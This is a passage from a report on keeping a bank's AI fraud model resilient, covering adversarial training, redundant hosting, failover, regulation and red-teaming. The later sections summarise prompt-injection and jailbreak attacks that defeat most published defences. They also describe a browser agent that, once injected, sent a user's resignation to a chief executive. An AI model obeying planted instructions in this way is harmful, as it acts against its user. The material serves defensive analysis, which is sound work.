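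|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 8 per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, limit of 4 per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, limit of 8 per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Among exact matches, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points. The best robust models do better than the averages but are still less accurate than ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the limit of 8 per colour value is right on 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

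Adversarial training has reduced accuracy much less in some applications. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* describes a chest X-ray model that stayed at about 90% accuracy on ordinary images while retraining steadily reduced the share of altered images that fooled it. The attacker used one fixed pattern for every X-ray, which is easier to defend against than a separate alteration for each. In *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (2023), adversarial training made models that detect intrusions in a car's internal network almost immune to the altered messages in the test, with slightly more false alarms. These cases suggest that the image benchmarks may overstate how much accuracy a fraud model would lose, but neither involved payments.

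Researchers are still trying to reduce the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes on unaltered images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its own method with nine others from the past five years that address the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Another option is to combine models. Among CIFAR-10 models hardened against changes of up to 8 per colour value, a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier came closest to the best ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images, but still trailed it by 4.27 points.

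Bunzel suggests that a loss of 2 points of accuracy may be an acceptable "insurance premium", while a loss of 10 may make a model unusable. For the bank, a one-point loss means 12 more missed frauds a day, costing £2,400 a day or £876,000 a year. That is about three times the loss from the four-day failure of the device feed, so hardening the model against a rare outage would not be worthwhile if it lowered accuracy by even one point.

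Thieves, by contrast, attack every day. Suppose the present model catches 80% of undisguised fraud and 30% of disguised fraud, and a hardened model catches 78% and 60%. The hardened model catches more fraud overall if more than one fraud in sixteen is disguised. Fraud detection is therefore probably one of the better uses of adversarial training. The training is harder to justify for a model that sorts the bank's own archived documents, because it would have few attackers.

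### The cost in computing

Ordinary training runs each batch of examples forwards and backwards through the network once. A seven-step PGD search adds seven more rounds, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing. A one-step search only doubles the computing needed for ordinary training.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) timed more than twenty methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, multi-step PGD took about 7,000 seconds (just under two hours) to train, while most one-step methods took between 1,800 and 3,000. The best one-step methods were nearly as accurate under attack as PGD. One of them, LIET, trained in 2,605 seconds and classified 49.99% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for the better of the two PGD versions.

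Training on one-step attacks is faster, but it risks what researchers call catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses almost all its robustness partway through training while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high. One method in the benchmark, ELLE, averaged 32% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Those figures would fit two runs at about 47% and one that had collapsed to about 3%. Because ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, developers who use the faster methods have to test the finished model against a stronger attack.

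Testing is also slow. Making one altered image for a strong test takes dozens of forward and backward passes, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The paper's experiments used only a quarter of the test images to reduce computation.

Each gain in robustness takes more compute than the last. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) fitted a straight line to accuracy under attack against the logarithm of training compute. On such a line, if ten times the compute adds five percentage points, the next five take another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original amount. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned only to give the same answer for every image.

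For a bank, the computing bill is probably the smaller of the two costs. Fraud models are tiny compared with language models, and the bank pays for the search when it trains the model, not each time a customer buys something. Large language models are far more expensive to train, so the multiple adds much more to the bill.

### Recovery through retraining

The strongest case for adversarial training assumes that developers harden the model before anyone attacks it. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model's accuracy fell and recovered when the attack came first.

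In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), researchers trained an image classifier on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until it reached about 70% accuracy. They used FGSM and PGD to alter the remaining photographs at random strengths between 0 and 1. They mixed altered and clean images, counted the classifier's mistakes, retrained it on the mixture and attacked it again, for about 30 rounds. Accuracy dropped at first, then recovered and went on to improve.

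Faddi and colleagues also tried to predict the curve with a resilience model. It estimates how much accuracy will change in each round from factors that harm it or help restore it, such as the strength of the alterations and the learning rate used in retraining. The version that tracked the changes best included interactions between these factors. A bank with similar records could estimate how many rounds of retraining it would need after a new kind of attack, which is more useful for planning than a single accuracy score.

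The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacker used the same two methods throughout, so the classifier had many chances to learn them. The strongest alterations may also have erased the pictures. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, any alteration above 0.5 could have done this. In that case, some of the recovered accuracy could have come from recognising traces of the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large FGSM alterations can overfit to them and remain defenceless against PGD. As Pan and colleagues note, the experiment also covered only a classifier, without the tools or memory of a larger AI system.

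The curve does show a repair. The classifier was exposed until its developers had collected the altered images and retrained it. At a bank, that interval would count towards the time to recover, and thieves would get through until it ended.

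## The case for redundant infrastructure

The bank stays exposed until retraining is finished, but a spare that is already running can keep the service going during many other kinds of repair.

People who would buy spares first want protection against failures that nobody foresees. A stress test needs a scenario and adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes to the inputs, but a spare host can take over whether the main one has lost power, flooded or crashed after a faulty update, and engineers can work out the cause later. The rules in the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) are also based on the premise that disruption is inevitable.

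Redundant infrastructure is meant to keep a service running when any one part fails. In the earlier two-hour hosting outage, the bank lost £16,000 because it had nowhere else to run the model. If a spare host had taken over within a minute, the bank would have lost about £130.

### What the bank can duplicate

The bank can buy spares at several levels, from a single server to service from a second hosting provider. Each spare protects against some failures but would fail along with the original in others.

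| Spare | Failure it covers | Failure it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Second server in the same building | A broken machine | A power cut to the building |
| Data centre in another region | A power cut, fire or flood | A fault in the provider's own control software |
| Second hosting provider | An outage across the whole first provider | A faulty update that the bank installs on both |
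| Second model, built differently | A flaw in one model | Blank or corrupt data that both models read |
| Second data feed | The loss of one supplier | An error at a source that both suppliers use |

*Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes similar layers for AI that runs on cars, sensors and other devices near where the data is collected. A self-driving car may carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and rely more on the others when one fails. These different sensors back each other up better than three identical cameras would, because fog that blocks a camera's view may leave the radar working.

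A spare system can sit idle until needed or share the daily work. An idle spare may fail to start or may still hold an outdated model. In an "active-active" design, every host handles real payments all the time, so the bank finds out quickly if one doesn't work. Form3, a payments technology company, says its active-active system runs on several cloud providers to keep payments moving when one has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. This is the company's description of its design, not a measured result.

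A second host protects against the failure of the first only if it can handle the full load alone. In its busiest hour, the bank receives 40 payments a second. If each host can score 30 a second, the two can keep up together, but when one fails, the wait at the other reaches the two-second limit within six seconds. Each host therefore needs capacity for 40 payments a second, or 80 in total. With three hosts, each needs capacity for only 20, or 60 in total, because any two can handle the peak.

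### How a failover works

A failover begins with a health check. A monitoring program outside both hosts might send the main host a test payment every ten seconds. The simplest check treats the host as healthy if it replies at all. A better one uses a payment whose correct score the bank already knows, so a wrong score also counts as a failure.

The program then needs a rule for when to switch. If it switches after one missed reply, a brief network fault will move the whole service unnecessarily. If it waits for ten, the bank goes without scores for well over a minute. Three misses, or about 30 seconds, might be a reasonable compromise. The program also can't distinguish a failed host from one it has lost contact with. If the old host is still running, both may update customers' records separately, so the program should block the old host from the records before it brings in the new one.

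The switch can redirect incoming payments to the spare in seconds if the spare is running and has the latest data. The fraud model depends on records of each customer's recent spending. If the bank copies those records to the spare every 15 minutes, the spare could be missing 12,500 payments, and it might score a thief's sixth rapid purchase as if it were the first.

Recovery usually takes longest. Engineers repair the main host, copy back the records it missed, and return a small share of payments to it before the rest. Until they finish, the service runs on the spare host without a backup.

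Switching to a backup model during an outage can look successful to the operator even when the user doesn't get the right answer. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated a language model provider's failure in 150 conversations, five times each, and sent the user's last question to another provider's model. The question always depended on a fact from the start of the conversation, such as the user's favourite cuisine. When their software forwarded the whole conversation, the backup model answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases. When it forwarded only the last message, the backup model always replied but never answered correctly.

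The zero was almost inevitable, because Pandey and Singh built that version to discard the history. They present this version as the industry standard, but they didn't test any rival product, and both work for Metriqual, which makes software for switching between providers. By their own account, one popular rival forwards the identical request, and requests in the usual format already contain the whole conversation, so the problem may be rarer than they suggest.

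When the test software ran five conversations at once, nearly all the history survived the switch. With 100, only about 28% did, because the software mixed up different users' conversations. At a bank, the same fault could show one customer another's details, and a failover drill run when few customers are online would probably miss it.

### Retry storms and circuit breakers

A failover can also overwhelm the spare. Pandey and Singh tried one spare provider whose free service accepted only 15 requests a minute. All 100 conversations moved to it at once. In what engineers call a retry storm, the software kept resending every rejected request exactly two seconds later until it crashed.

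The standard remedy is to double the wait after each failure and add a random fraction of a second, so that the requests spread out. Pandey and Singh's version waits between one and two seconds after the first failure, two to three after the second, and never more than 30. This stops the surge of retries but does not raise the spare's limit. At 15 requests a minute, the spare needs almost seven minutes to handle one request from each of 100 conversations, so the bank has to arrange enough capacity beforehand.

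A circuit breaker cuts off requests to a failing component before they pile up. Suppose the bank's software asks a supplier for device data on every payment. While the requests succeed, the breaker is "closed" and lets them through. After 20 failures in a row, it "opens", and the software goes straight to a fallback instead of making each customer wait for a reply that won't come. Thirty seconds later, the breaker lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise, it stays open for another 30 seconds.

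The pause also gives the supplier a chance to recover without a flood of repeated requests. But an ordinary breaker reacts only to errors and delays, so if the supplier returns blank device data on time, the breaker stays closed and the model keeps scoring.

### Falling back on rules and people

When no spare can do the job, the bank needs a simpler fallback, such as a short list of fixed rules. One rule might refuse any online payment above £500 to a merchant the customer has never used. Suppose the rules catch 45% of fraud. If they take over at the start of the two-hour hosting outage, the bank misses 35 extra frauds instead of 80 and loses £7,000 instead of £16,000. The rules have to run somewhere other than the failed host, and someone has to keep them up to date, because thieves who discover the £500 limit will keep their payments below it.

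Human review alone can't replace the model. The bank's investigators can check 3,000 of the 1.2 million payments made each day, or one in 400. They can help once the rules have picked out the most suspicious payments, but if the rules pick out 10,000 a day, each day's list will take more than three days to clear.

### Why a copy of the model is not enough

A second copy of the same model protects the bank against machine failure but not against a bad input, because both copies have the same parameters and give the same payment the same score.

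A model built differently has a better chance of catching what the first one misses. Sen and Dasgupta suggest keeping several models, possibly with different designs or training data, and checking their outputs against one another. Suppose two models each miss 20% of fraud. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both, so the bank could catch 96% by stopping every payment that either model flags. But the present model also flags 1,440 honest payments a day. If the second flags a different 1,440, the investigators will receive about 4,000 payments a day, a third more than they can check.

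The mistakes are probably related, since some frauds look honest on all the evidence the bank holds. An attack designed for one model can also work on another, as Mądry and colleagues' test with a separately trained copy suggests.

The second model may be most useful as an alarm. If the two models normally disagree about one payment in 500, and one morning they disagree about one in 20, an engineer should look at the inputs. With a second model that did not use device data, the bank would probably have discovered the failed feed within hours and avoided most of its £288,000 loss.

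### What a second provider gains

Suppose the bank's hosting provider is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at once for only 0.5% of 0.5% of the time. This cuts downtime by a factor of 200, to about 13 minutes a year.

Independence is a strong assumption. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent components, such as a faulty update to software that both providers use. Let *u* be the share of time each provider is down, and *β* the share of that downtime that comes from common causes. The share of time when both are down is roughly:

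*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)²

The first term is the downtime from common causes, and the second is the chance that separate failures overlap. If *β* is a tenth, common causes produce 4.4 hours of downtime a year and overlapping failures add just under 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours. The improvement falls from 200-fold to about 10-fold.

| Hosting | Share of downtime from common causes | Time with no host per year | Improvement | Yearly loss at £8,000 an hour |
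|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | – | 44 hours | – | £350,000 |
| Two providers | None | 13 minutes | 200-fold | £1,800 |
| Two providers | 1% | 39 minutes | 67-fold | £5,200 |
| Two providers | 10% | 4.6 hours | 10-fold | £36,500 |
| Two providers | 50% | 22 hours | 2-fold | £176,000 |

The loss of independence looks worse as a ratio than in money. When a tenth of the downtime has common causes, the second provider still saves the bank about £314,000 of the £350,000. It is worth having if its total cost, including the staff to run it, is less than that saving.

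A third provider would be a poor purchase, because it would remove the 11 minutes of overlap but none of the 4.4 hours from common causes. Halving the common causes would save more than two hours. One easy way for the bank to reduce them is to install its own updates on one host a day before the other.

The switch to the backup also has to work. If it fails one time in ten, the bank is down for about a tenth of the main provider's outages, which adds another 4.4 hours of downtime a year. Real backups do sometimes fail together, but the bank will see too few joint failures of its own to measure *β*, so it will have to guess.

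Each spare is also one more system to patch and guard, and Sen and Dasgupta warn that redundancy can give attackers more targets if nobody secures it properly.

### Rules about whether the service survives

Regulators already require banks to do much of this planning. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) contrasts two sets of rules for AI in finance. Rules such as the EU's AI Act mainly cover whether a system is trustworthy, for example accurate, fair and well documented, while operational-resilience rules cover whether the service survives when a system fails. Shelby argues that a bank can meet every requirement for trustworthy AI and still depend on one outside model with no way to carry on without it. Separate teams tend to handle the two sets of rules, so the people who check a model for fairness may never consider what would replace it.

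The contrast is slightly overstated, because Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and NIST's guidance on trustworthy AI includes resilience. But both concern the AI system, and Shelby is right that a bank also has to plan for the payment service around it.

Under the UK rules, a bank identifies its important business services, those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the integrity of markets. For each service it sets an impact tolerance, the point at which disruption would begin to have either effect. It then maps the people, technology and data behind the service and tests whether it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules came into force in March 2022, and the FCA gave firms until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. Card payments would probably count as an important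 service, and the bank would map the fraud model as part of the technology behind them.

The FCA gives the example of a fictional electronic-money firm that handles 3 million transactions a day and sets its tolerance at two hours. Every tolerance must include a time limit, but firms can add other measures, such as the share of normal capacity still available. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* explains that two firms may set different tolerances for similar services because their customers differ.

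The FCA also says that firms should not assume in their tests that a substitute will still work when the original fails if both rely on the same systems, processes or people. A bank that pays a supplier to run a service is still responsible for keeping that service within tolerance.

The EU's counterpart is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must be able to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption to their computer systems, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. DORA's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022), in Springlex's copy, requires firms to set up backup systems and document how they will restore data with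 minimum downtime. Shelby notes that AI supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so the duties to test systems, report incidents and oversee suppliers also apply to it.

### Shelby's framework

Shelby proposes applying these existing methods to AI instead of building a separate process. The bank lists every AI component behind each important service, including any in software it has bought. It then judges how critical each component is and how easily the service could continue without it.

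A component is substitutable if the bank could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is degradable if the service could revert to rules or people within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. These judgements place the component in one of four tiers of Shelby's criticality-substitutability matrix.

| Tier | Criticality | Without the AI component | Treatment |
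|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback and set a tolerance for running without the component |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it and stop it spreading unnoticed into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

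In one of Shelby's three examples, which closely resembles the bank's fraud model, a firm replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the old rules and has no other fallback, the model belongs in tier 1. By the same logic, the model would be in tier 2 if the firm kept the rules in working order. In another example, a customer-service chatbot is in tier 2 because the firm still has a staffed contact centre. If the firm cuts those staff to save money, the chatbot moves towards tier 1 even though its software hasn't changed.

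The examples lead to Shelby's fallback doctrine, that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The bank needs enough people who remember how to do the work without the AI and practise it often. Otherwise Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the component as irreducible. A plan that said "investigators will review payments manually" would fail at once because this bank has far too few investigators.

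Shelby also wants impact tolerances to cover wrong answers. The four days of weak fraud detection would not have breached a limit of two hours' downtime, because the model never stopped running. The bank could add a five-hour limit on the time its catch rate spends below the intended 75%. At the 50% rate in that incident, five hours would cost £15,000, about as much as two hours with no scores.

The bank should not always switch to its fallback at such a limit, as Shelby proposes. In that incident the weakened model still caught 50% of fraud, and the fallback's fixed rules catch only 45%. The bank would do better to leave the model running while it repaired the feed.

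The FCA's rules already allow a tolerance of this kind, but they may not require one. The FCA describes intolerable harm as harm from which customers cannot easily recover. If the bank refunds the stolen money promptly, four days of extra fraud might count only as an inconvenience.

Shelby supports the framework with three illustrative cases but no trial at a real firm, and gives no data on how often firms overlook these dependencies. Shelby acknowledges that a bank will struggle to monitor a model it can reach only through a supplier's interface, and that the tiers rest on judgement. Two managers could easily put the same model in different tiers. Even so, a bank can find out in an afternoon whether anyone still maintains the old rules, and the answer could change what it buys.

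### Providers that many banks share

Shelby's last step is to add up everything that depends on one provider. The same language model might run the customer-service chatbot, several staff tools and the document checks for new customers. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but one outage would stop them all.

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said a single failure can "reverberate" when thousands of firms share a provider, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. If a large provider fails and its customers all move to the next largest, that provider could run short of capacity, much as the free service did in Pandey and Singh's test. No bank can see how many others have chosen the same backup provider.

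The UK government can now designate such suppliers as critical third parties and place them under regulators' oversight. The first designations took effect in July 2026, although Shelby's paper, dated that month, treats them as still to come. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the designated companies as Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They will have to run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that a second round in November brought the total to nine. The EU had designated 19 providers under DORA by the first UK round, according to Linklaters' *UK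 designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

Oversight may make the providers fail less often, but it doesn't give a bank a second provider. It covers only specific services, and banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. None of the nine designated providers is a specialist AI developer. The Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate particular AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

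## Adversarial inputs and whether hardening holds against new attacks

A thief changes his methods when a bank's fraud model starts refusing his payments, whereas a power cut is the same problem whether or not the bank has a second host. Developers can train the model only on attacks they can think of or generate, and the thief can then try something else.

Supporters and critics of adversarial training agree that it helps against the attacks used in training. Supporters expect each round of hardening to make the next successful attack harder to find, until most attackers give up. Critics expect determined attackers to find one anyway, and would rather spend the money on limiting the damage.

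### The record on image classifiers

Supporters have their best evidence in image classification, where researchers can state exactly which changes the attacker may make. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the AutoAttack tests on hardened image models. Bunzel lists the most robust model in each of its four categories:

| Images and allowed change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
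|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 8 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, limit of 4 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, limit of 8 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% |

One research group built all four. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. The ranking also depends on which copy of the leaderboard is used, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* puts a different model first on CIFAR-10.

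In late 2020, RobustBench listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 model that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened three years earlier scored 44.04% under attack, and the best model at the time scored 65.87%. The best score has risen much more slowly since then, by about nine points.

The 44.04% is more encouraging than it looks because it is less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 against the strongest attack they tried. AutoAttack, which other researchers published in 2020, was a new attack within the same limits, and it made little difference to a model hardened in this way.

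By contrast, four of the 45 defences on the same list scored below 2%, hardly better than no defence, and two of them had appeared at leading conferences. A defence can look strong simply because its developers tested it against weak attacks.

Even AutoAttack is a fixed set of tests. Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the defence. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, describes them as too slow and too varied to standardise, so it invites outsiders to submit their own. The leaderboard's accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

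### When the attacker changes the type of attack

The leaderboard scores also apply only to attackers who stay within the limits used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested attacks outside those limits. They hardened a CIFAR-10 model against small changes spread over every pixel, then let the attacker choose, for each image, between those changes and a second type. The second type was either a larger change concentrated on fewer pixels or a slight rotation and shift of the whole picture.

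| Types of change used in training | Accuracy when the attacker may also concentrate the change | Accuracy when the attacker may also rotate and shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Spread changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Both types the attacker may use | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The hardened model scored 71.0% against spread changes alone, so giving the attacker a second type of change removed most of its protection. Training on both types recovered much of the loss, though the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of types. Some protection also carried over between types, as a model trained only on concentrated changes scored 53.1% when the attacker could use either type.

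A simple fraud detection example shows why the two types can conflict. Suppose a bank has one strong signal, which reads 1 for fraud and −1 for an honest payment, and 100 weak signals, which average 0.1 for fraud and −0.1 for honest payments. Model A uses only the strong signal. Model B adds up the weak ones, which gives a score of about 10 for a fraud. Each model flags any payment with a positive score.

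If a thief can lower every signal by 0.2, model A's score falls to 0.8 and it still flags the payment, but model B's score falls from 10 to −10 and it misses the payment. If the thief can instead lower any one signal by 2, model A's score falls to −1, while model B's falls only to 8. Relying on the strong signal therefore protects the bank against the first attack but exposes it to the second.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a setting like this one, no model can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks. They add that the setting is far simpler than real data, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Their experiments suggest a milder conflict, with models that resist several types of attack usually 5 to 10 points less accurate than models that resist one.

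The attacker can also combine types of change. The model trained on spread changes and rotations separately, but not together, fell from 65.7% to 56.0% accuracy when the attacker applied a weaker form of each to the same picture.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 points across ten hardened CIFAR-10 models. This appears to be the accuracy lost when the attacker can choose among several types of change to the input. If so, newer models still have the weakness that Tramèr and Boneh found.

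### Language models under adaptive attack

Hardening has worked much less well for language models. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model do something its developers have forbidden, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an attached receipt.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. They ran an online competition with more than 500 people and used automated attackers that learned from each failed attempt, choosing for each defence the automated method they thought most likely to work. Most of the 12 defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

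Three of the defences trained the model on examples of attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark of tasks for AI agents, but 96% against the adaptive attacker. The attacker also beat the other two, Circuit Breakers on every item in a standard jailbreak test and StruQ in every case tried.

Defences that don't change the model itself did no better. For two that reword or rearrange the model's instructions, the attack success rate rose from about 1% to more than 95%. Three of the four filters, which are separate models that screen the text for attacks, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

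The study is strong evidence against training on a list of known attacks, but weaker evidence against adversarial training of the kind Mądry and colleagues developed, which keeps searching for the worst input throughout training. Nasr and colleagues make this distinction themselves, saying that only the continuing search has given image models meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it covered.

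The researchers also gave their attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. Supporters of hardening mostly claim that it increases that effort. A defence that fails 96% of the time after days of searching might still stop an attacker who has only an hour, so the study does not test their main claim.

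### Hardening as a continuous process

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes something closer to a continuing search for attacks, used to defend an AI agent that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent and let it try each attack in a simulator first. The attacking model had access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders do not, and it learned from the attacks that worked.

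It found attacks that OpenAI's human testers and outside reports had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeeded, released it to all users, and continued the search. The company can also feed attacks it sees in real use into the same process.

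This works better against an adaptive attacker than a fixed list does, because the defender's attacks change too. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the new version improved or whether it resists kinds of attack the search has never produced. The company says the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

Its advice to users relies partly on protections other than training. It suggests keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, checking purchases and emails before confirming them, and giving the agent narrow instructions. These steps reduce the harm an attack can do when the training fails.

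### What a passed red-team test shows

Red-teaming is the stress test best suited to this shock because the testers can adapt as a real attacker would. A simpler test uses a fixed set of difficult messages. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* describes one testing company's procedure, in which the tester defines what the model may do, sorts the test messages into those within and outside that scope, judges each response and gives the model a score. The bank could run this overnight after every update. But MetaSecAlign's 2% also came from a fixed set, and it did not show what an adaptive attacker could do.

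Human testers remain hard to replace. Nasr and colleagues directly compared them with an automated search in part of their study. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A bank that relied on the automated search alone would have declared nearly a third of those cases safe. The comparison slightly favors the humans, since hundreds of them had a chance to find each attack, but real attackers are also numerous.

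Suppose the bank's testers make 500 attempts to trick its customer-service model into approving a refund, and all of them fail. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the bank could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such attacks succeed. But even with a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

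A skilled attacker's attempts are not independent either, because he learns from each failure. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove that a defence is robust. A test can only fail to break the defence, so how much a pass shows depends on how hard the testers tried. The bank should give testers full details of the safeguards and record how long they worked, what they knew about the defence and how many attempts they made.

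A failure is much more informative than a pass, since one successful attack proves that the weakness exists. Red-teaming is therefore a good way to stop an unsafe launch but a poor way to certify that a system is safe. It also supplies the examples that adversarial training needs, as in OpenAI's process, so the two methods compete for money less than their supporters sometimes suggest.

### Why attacks transfer to a second model

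A spare copy of the fraud model doesn't help here, so the bank would need a second model built differently. But attacks often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another. Two models trained on similar payments to do the same job tend to learn similar dividing lines between fraud and honest spending, so a fraudulent payment that gets past one often gets past the other.

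*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists transfer as one way to attack systems whose workings are secret. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it and uses them on the real system. The survey's example targets include trading agents and groups of fraud models that work together.

Usually, only some of the attacks built on one model also fool another. Attacks built on a separate copy of Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network fooled the original about two-thirds as often as attacks built on the original itself. A second model therefore has some value, but how much depends on how often both models fail on the same input.

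Suppose, as before, that the bank's fraud model misses 70% of disguised frauds, and that a second model also misses 70%. If their failures were unrelated, 49% of disguised frauds would get past both, so the second model would stop 21 more in every hundred. If nine in ten of the disguises that fool the first model also fool the second, 63% would get past both, and the second model would stop only seven more in every hundred.

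An adaptive thief can reduce the benefit further. He does not need to know there are two models, because he can keep adjusting his payments until one goes through. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues' attacks still got past the main model and its filters together.

Tramèr and Boneh warn that two models, each resistant to one type of attack, may resist neither type when used together. If the models disagree about a picture, there is no way to tell which is right. This matters less in fraud screening, because the bank can stop any payment that either model flags and accept the extra false alarms. But a thief who combines both types of disguise in one payment may still fool both models.

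The second model will probably help most if it uses evidence the thief can't alter, such as the customer's spending history. Two models that both rely on the amount and hour of a purchase will fail together, no matter how different their software is.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Another option is to assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what the model can do. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

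SQL injection is an attack in which someone types a database command into a form that should hold ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers learned to prevent it by marking which parts of a request are commands and which are data, so that the database never runs the data. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, with no such division, and predicts what comes next.

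Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that outsiders may always be able to mislead. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

His main recommendation is to limit the model's actions with fixed safeguards that do not depend on its judgement. One rule he cites is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. Under this rule, the bank's assistant could open a dispute while reading a customer's message, as the customer could, but could not approve the refund. He also recommends logging what the model tries to do, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the early failures can reveal the attack.

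A fixed limit on refunds helps even if attackers adapt. Suppose 100 attackers a day each try to trick a bank's assistant into a £500 refund. If MetaSecAlign's results applied here, 96 would succeed against an untrained model, whether they used old or new attacks. Against a trained model, 2 would succeed with old attacks and 96 with new ones. The bank could also require staff approval for any refund above £50.

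| Protection | Daily loss, old attacks | Daily loss, new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | £1,000 | £48,000 |
| £50 limit only | £4,800 | £4,800 |
| Both | £100 | £4,800 |

If the bank can choose only one, training is better against attackers who keep using old methods, but the limit is far better if they adapt. The limit would make honest customers with larger claims wait for a person. Attackers could also send ten times as many messages, so the bank would need to cap the day's total refunds too.

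For the fraud model, the equivalent might be to ask customers to confirm in the bank's app any first payment of more than £300 to a merchant, whatever score the model gives. A thief with only the card details could not confirm the payment, but could still make several smaller ones, which the model would have to catch.

### How realistic the attacks are in banking

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on photographs and chat assistants, which leave out restrictions that a thief faces when trying to fool a bank's fraud model. Zeng and colleagues point out that an attack on financial AI has to look plausible. For example, altered company accounts still have to add up, and an attacker in a market may have to spend money to change the data.

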